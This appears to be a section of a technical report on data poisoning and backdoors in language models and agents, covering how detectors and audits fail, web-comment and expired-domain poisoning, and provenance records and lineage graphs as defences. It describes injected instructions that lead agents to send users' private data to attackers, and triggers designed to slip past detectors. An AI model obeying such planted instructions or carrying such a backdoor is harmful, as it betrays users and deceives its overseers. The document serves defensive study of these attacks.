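The 99% true-positive rate is the doubtful figure. An operator can estimate the false-positive rate by running the detector on a sample of the corpus, because nearly every document in it is clean. Measuring the true-positive rate requires known poisoned examples, which come from attacks that researchers already understand. A detector tuned to visible triggers may catch almost all of these and still miss poisoned examples without a visible trigger. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a language model given a description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the disguised examples.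 At that rate, about 235 of the 250 documents would remain, close to the number with which the attack succeeded.

### What several agents make possible

An operator with several agents can train some with a suspect source and some without it. If the error appears only in agents trained with the source, the source probably contributed to it. The agents should otherwise use the same settings, because the step size alone can determine whether they learn a backdoor. Removing a source also leaves less data, so the operator should train a third group after removing an equal amount of data from an unsuspected source instead.

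The comparison needs to be repeated when a poison affects only some agents. At a transfer rate of 0.4, there is an 8% chance that none of five agents trained with the poisoned source will show the error. At 0.7, the chance is 0.2%. Removing one source may also change nothing if another contains the same poison.

Xiao and Aranguri compared removing individual suspicious pairs with removing whole sources. For the latter, they identified the four language models whose preferred answers were most overrepresented among the suspicious pairs, removed everything those models had contributed, and retrained OLMo 2. With their best ranking method, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 1.2%, a larger drop than from any removal of individual pairs. An auditor may therefore get good results by identifying a bad source, without classifying every example correctly.

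Testing many sources one by one takes many training runs, but an operator can test several at once. With seven sources and three agents, each source can go to a different combination of agents, such as A alone or both A and B. If only A and C show the error, the poisoned source is probably the one that went to A and C but not B. This design works if exactly one source is poisoned and it reliably produces the error in agents trained on it. If the transfer rate is 0.7, a poisoned source that went to all three agents would produce the error in all three only 34% of the time, so each agent in the design would need several separately trained copies.

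All of these comparisons require an input on which the error appears, and an unexpected shared error can provide one. If three reviewers approve a contract that any lawyer would refer, while a model trained on other data refers it, it makes sense to check the reviewers' shared training data. The shared error does not prove poisoning, since agents often choose the same wrong answer on hard questions without it. It deserves more attention when the case is easy and the agents are confident.

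Agreement between agents on ordinary inputs is no evidence that the pool is clean. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the pool contains a backdoor, then finds that the three reviewers agree on all of 1,000 test contracts. If none of the contracts contains the trigger, this result is about equally likely whether the pool is clean or poisoned, so the chance of a backdoor is still about 1%. Agents trained on the pool may also be unreliable judges of its contents, because they may have learned to treat the poisoned examples as normal.

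### Auditing the trained model

Examining the trained model can expose a fault even when an audit finds that every training example looks harmless. An auditor can ask the model questions, compare it with an earlier version, or search for an input that reliably causes a particular error.

Xiao and Aranguri found OLMo 2's fault through such a comparison. They compared the answers the model gave to real users' prompts before and after it was trained on pairs of answers, and grouped the changes by the training pairs that seemed to explain them. One group contained harmful requests that the earlier version had refused. They had not designed the method to look for harmful answers, but a person still had to recognise that this group mattered. Standard safety tests miss the fault because they rarely add a word limit or other formatting instruction to a harmful request.

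Real users often add such instructions, so a sample of their prompts was enough to reveal the problem. An attacker's trigger, however, may never occur in ordinary use. A three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. The auditor would also need to pair each one with a request that could elicit the planted behaviour.

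Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that consistently produces one answer. Shan and colleagues searched the training data for the triggers it recovered. Against simple image backdoors, this search had a precision of 91 to 99% and a recall of about 97%. Neural Cleanse found no trigger when the trigger was a physical object, such as a pair of glasses, or a pattern of features in a malware file.

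Questioning a model has a similar limit. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions revealed an always-active slant but worked much less well when the slant needed a trigger. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that audits of trained models are expensive and can miss small, well-placed distortions. He adds that dormant poison leaves defenders unsure whether a model or dataset is clean. If the trigger appears and causes a failure, investigators can get the input they lacked, but they can trace the failure only if the operator has kept that input, the model and its training data.

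## How does poison enter a common pool, and what can provenance records do about it?

Auditors look for poison in the content of the data or in the behaviour of a trained model. Even when a poisoned example looks like any other, an operator may be able to use records to find out who supplied it and which agents trained on it. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it, and lineage is the chain from one dataset to those derived from it. Which record is most useful depends on how the poison entered the pool.

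### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some large datasets, especially of images, contain web addresses instead of the files themselves, and each developer downloads the files separately. Whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the developer receives, which may differ from what the dataset's makers saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning. An attacker can do it without a break-in by buying a web domain whose registration has lapsed. The researchers bought domains that datasets still listed and recorded the requests that arrived, 75% of which came from a single downloading program, img2dataset.

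A content hash can prevent this attack. The dataset's makers run each file xᵢ through a cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-256, and publish the result:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and discards the file if its hash differs from the one the makers calculated. This stops the attack completely, provided the makers calculated their hash before the attacker changed the file.

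When Carlini and colleagues did their study, only two of the datasets they examined included such hashes, and most of the scripts people used to download those two didn't check them. The researchers added a hash check to img2dataset and published hashes for the datasets whose original or nearly original files they had. But websites also change files harmlessly, such as by resizing an image or correcting a page, and a strict check rejects those files too. If a fifth of the files had changed harmlessly, the developer would lose a fifth of the dataset to exclude perhaps a handful of poisoned files.

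Those counts date from 2023, and the later evidence on practice is indirect. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. In three, the researchers trained on data scraped from the internet without any way to verify its integrity and safety, and in 17 more they probably did so. None of the 20 papers discussed the risk. The review doesn't show whether any of this data was poisoned or what commercial developers do, but it suggests that even security researchers often skip the check.

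Split-view poisoning matters less for text from Common Crawl, because the archive stores the pages themselves. A later change to a page doesn't affect the stored copy, so an attacker has to act before the crawler arrives.

### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can do that without owning a website, by posting comments on pages that accept them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. Their method multiplies three probabilities:

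P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 web pages they sampled from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into saved copies of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. If an attacker could comment on every suitable page, the poisoned pages would make up roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus.

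At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with a comment section, which most pages lack. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor, but the attacker controlled each whole document. These comments averaged 37.5 words on somebody else's page, so 250 such pages are not equivalent. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test, rewriting removed the kind of poison that makes a model output gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

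Graf and colleagues then trained models on text containing short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, which trains a model on clean examples of helpful answers. The table shows the percentage-point increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, for two shares of poison in the pretraining text.

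| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger models picked up more of the bias from the smallest dose. After tuning, the two largest models kept only 1 to 3 points of it at either dose. The test used 20 pairs of sentences for each of three rivalries, so differences this small may be due to chance. The doses were also high for a real attack. If an average page has 1,000 words, an attacker who reached every comment section would contribute only about 0.005% of the text.

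The experiment shows that comments can bias a pretrained model, but gives only weak evidence that the bias survives in the instruction-tuned models people use. A backdoor with a rare trigger might survive instruction tuning better, because clean examples would seldom contradict it, but the experiment didn't test one.

A content hash doesn't protect against poisoned comments, because the comment was already on the page when the crawler copied it. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing dated snapshots of the same page, treating newly added comments as a higher risk, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. To do this, a developer needs to know which words on a page came from visitors, but current filters evaluate the page as a whole.

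### Agents that gather training data in a compromised environment

Developers often train a cheaper agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of what a stronger teacher agent read and did. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can hide a harmful instruction in its text. If the teacher obeys, the trace demonstrates the harmful action, and the developer adds it to the training data, so the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset.

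*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two standard sets of tasks. In one, agents handled customer requests for a shop, and 200 of about 4,000 training examples were poisoned. In the other, agents browsed the web, and 1,242 of about 54,000 were poisoned. The harmful action was to send the user's private information to the attacker. When the hidden text appeared again, the trained agents did this in 100% of the shop tasks and 92% of the web tasks. Before the agents trained on the traces, the same text had worked in only 17% of the shop tasks and 41% of the web tasks.

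Training also raised the agents' success rate from 23% to 44% on the shop tasks and from 0.6% to 16% on the web tasks, so a developer who checked only performance would see an improvement. Screening the traces by content helped little. The best of four screening models found 69% of the poisoned web traces without false alarms, but none found more than 21% of the poisoned shop traces.

The developer could instead record which site or tool supplied the text at each step of a trace, and on what date. These records don't prevent the attack, but if a tool later proves to have been compromised, the developer can find every trace in the dataset that used it, including those that look harmless.

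The record should also name the model each agent started from. Boisvert and colleagues took agents that already had a backdoor and trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on the tool-use tasks and every time on the web tasks. Even a complete record of that fine-tuning data would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Synthetic data from a poisoned model

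A poisoned model can also write training data for other models. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the data used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, then counted how many of its answers to new questions contained the planted content.

Ordinary poison rarely passed from one model to the next. Five standard backdoors, each tested with three harmful behaviours, left planted content in at most 0.45% of the answers, although several of them worked almost every time when the trigger appeared. Planted opinions and false facts reached at most 1.1%. (The paper's text gives an upper limit of 0.1%, but its tables show higher figures.) The rates were low because a poisoned model produces planted content mostly when a question contains the trigger or concerns the chosen subject, and at most 0.24% of questions were relevant in the large question sets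 that Liang and colleagues examined. Poisoning the first model more heavily doesn't raise that share, because the next developer chooses the questions.

The researchers then modified the attack by putting the planted text inside answers to unrelated questions, so that the model learned to produce it in almost any context. In most versions, the text appeared in tens of percent of the synthetic answers, with a high of 88%. When they trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's answers, the ordinary attacks faded after the first generation, but the modified attack did not.

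This makes the poison easier to notice, because an insult to a politician looks odd in a travel itinerary. One detector, which looks for abrupt changes in how predictable the wording is, caught 87% of randomly placed insertions. It caught only 29% when the attacker had chosen the position carefully and used a language model to smooth the transitions. In both cases it also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples.

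*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (De Muri et al., 2026) shows that most backdoors fail to pass from a teacher model's text to a student model because the trigger is too rare in that text. De Muri and colleagues got around this with a trigger made of several words that are each common but seldom occur together.

Subliminal learning needs no planted text, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) argues that any data from the teacher carries its traits if the student started from the same weights. It is less clear whether backdoors spread this way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports that a backdoor for refusing requests did not pass through sequences of numbers, which fits the idea that a backdoor leaves a teacher's output unchanged when the trigger is absent. But in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred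 part of a backdoor through unrelated data. Their student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. They found that the amount of transfer depends on the training set-up, which may explain why the two results differ.

The useful record here is a log of which model wrote each example and which weights that model started from. The log needs the exact version, because a product name can cover several models. Evertz and colleagues tried to make two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal a secret, and succeeded in 5% of attempts with one and 16% with the other. Of the 72 papers they reviewed, 53 described the models used too vaguely to identify them.

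A provenance log should name the models that graded the training data as well as those that wrote it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only judges it, so a log that lists only who wrote the text can omit the teacher. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) warns that people who use a third party's model as a teacher often can't verify whether it has hidden behaviours.

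### Which record helps with which route?

Another record, the signed manifest, protects data on its way from the publisher to the developer. It lists a dataset's files and their hashes, and the publisher signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

| How the poison enters | Record that helps | What remains possible |
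|---|---|---|
| A page changes after a dataset lists it | Content hash | Poison already there when the makers calculated the hash |
| A visitor posts comments | Dated snapshots and the identity of the source | Comments older than the first snapshot |
| A teacher agent works in a compromised environment | The site or tool behind each step | A compromised tool that nobody has discovered |
| A poisoned model writes or grades data | Log of exact model versions | A backdoored model that nobody has discovered |
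| Someone replaces files after publication | Signed manifest | Poison added before the publisher signed |

Hashes and signatures can block an attack before training. The other records mostly help after someone finds a problem, because they show which data to remove.

Provenance records cannot stop malicious content that comes from a genuine source. Suppose one of the company's long-standing suppliers adds the delivery phrase to its own contracts. The hashes match, the dates are right and the signature is valid, because the contracts came from that supplier. Traces from a compromised environment would also pass, since an honest collector would sign them along with the rest. Even when the records show where an example came from, the operator still has to decide whether to trust it.

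### How datasets inherit from one another

Many fine-tuning datasets are made from earlier ones, and their makers describe the sources in scattered web pages and papers. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a group of language-model agents to reconstruct these links, starting with 83 widely used datasets. For each dataset, the agents collected its description page, code repository, blog posts and papers, then listed the datasets its makers had used, with evidence and a confidence level for each link.

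Another agent merged different names for the same dataset and removed impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People checked the low-confidence links. The system then repeated the process for every source it had found. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. A few datasets were sources for many others. One collection of mathematics problems was a direct source for 19 datasets and another for 14, so a fault in either could spread to many datasets.

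Li and colleagues showed this kind of spread with test questions. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and a model that has trained on them can get a misleadingly high score. Two datasets had taken problems directly from Omni-MATH and contained 79% and 58% of it. A third, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% because it drew on those two, although its makers had not added the benchmark themselves. Altogether, 19 datasets contained questions from at least one of five benchmarks.

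A poisoned example could take the same path from dataset to dataset. But a dataset doesn't always inherit everything from its sources. Caco-1.3M ended up with much less of the benchmark than either of its sources. The graph shows which datasets a fault could have reached, but confirming that it reached them requires comparing their contents.

Inheritance can also duplicate poisoned examples. In one dataset, 46% of the examples were redundant because its makers had included the same source by more than one path. If a source with 125 poisoned examples is included twice, the model trains on 250 of them. Removing exact duplicates prevents this, though slightly reworded copies would remain.

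The reconstruction depends on what makers choose to document, so it misses any source they forgot or concealed. Where documentation exists, it can reveal shared sources that aren't obvious from the datasets' names. Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb are separate corpora for training language models. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for the first and all of those in the other two. Three agents trained on these three corpora would share one main source, although the makers of each corpus filter the pages differently.

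### How many votes can one source reach?

An operator can use a lineage graph to find the sources that could decide a vote. Suppose the company replaces its contract reviewers with three agents. Agent A is trained on a web corpus (W) and a set of synthetic contracts (S1), agent B on W and a second set of synthetic contracts (S2), and agent C on S2 and a licensed legal library (L).

A majority needs only two votes, so the design may be unsafe even though no source reaches all three agents. For each source s, the operator should count R(s), the number of agents that the graph connects to it. If R(s) is at least v, the number of votes needed, poison in that one source could decide the outcome.

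| Source | Agents reached | R(s) | Could decide a majority vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | A and B | 2 | Yes |
| S1 | A | 1 | No |
| S2 | B and C | 2 | Yes |
| L | C | 1 | No |

The answer depends on the voting rule. If the company requires all three agents to approve a contract, poison in a single source can't force an approval, though poison in both W and L could. Under the same rule, poison in any one of the four sources could block a contract.

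R(s) measures the worst a source could do. Suppose poison in S2 takes hold independently in each agent that trains on it, and agent A judges the contract correctly. The planted approval then wins only if both B and C learn the backdoor. Compared with a pool shared by all three agents, this partial separation lowers the probability that the planted approval wins from 78% to 49% at a transfer rate of 0.7, and from 35% to 16% at 0.4.

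Indirect links count too. If the model that wrote S2 had trained on W, W would reach C through S2, and R(W) would rise to 3. The experiments on synthetic data suggest that ordinary poison would seldom survive that extra step, so the operator could mark the link as weaker but should not omit it. To keep every source below two votes, three agents with two sources each would need six sources, none derived from another or from a shared earlier source.

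If the company learns that S2 is poisoned, it follows the links forward from S2 in the same graph and withdraws B and C. It can keep A, but one model can't hold a vote alone, so people must take over some of the work until the company has trained replacements. The company also has to review past decisions. Every approval needed two votes, so at least one came from B or C. The most urgent cases are those in which A voted to refer the contract to a lawyer and B and C outvoted it.

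Dates and hashes can limit what the company has to withdraw. Suppose the poison entered S2 in May, and the records show that B trained on a copy from March whose hash matches the clean version. The company can then keep B in service and withdraw only C. If the records gave only the dataset's name, the company would have to withdraw both.

### Do current rules require enough detail?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Providers also report on synthetic data and the models that generated it. They can state the total amount of data in broad bands, and the highest band for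 text is anything above 10 trillion tokens.

A summary like this can show that two models share a source, but it isn't detailed enough to measure the overlap. Suppose two developers both list a news site with 5 million pages, and each took 2 million of them. They could share all 2 million pages or none. The list may also omit an attacker's website, because a small site is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of training datasets and has the same weakness.

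In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a more detailed guide to securing AI data. It recommends tracking provenance, checking data against cryptographic hashes and using digital signatures. Two developers with such records could measure how much their data overlaps by comparing document hashes and counting the matches, though they would miss reworded copies, whose hashes differ. But the guide is voluntary and doesn't ask developers to publish these records, so an operator who buys models from several companies still can't make the comparison.

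Many developers choose to disclose very little about their training data. Evertz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI described only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". An operator who fine-tunes three closed models can keep perfect records of the fine-tuning data and still know almost nothing about the models' earlier training data. Since most large models learn from the public web, the cautious course is to add one undisclosed web source to the graph and connect it to all three agents, which gives that source an R(s) of 3.
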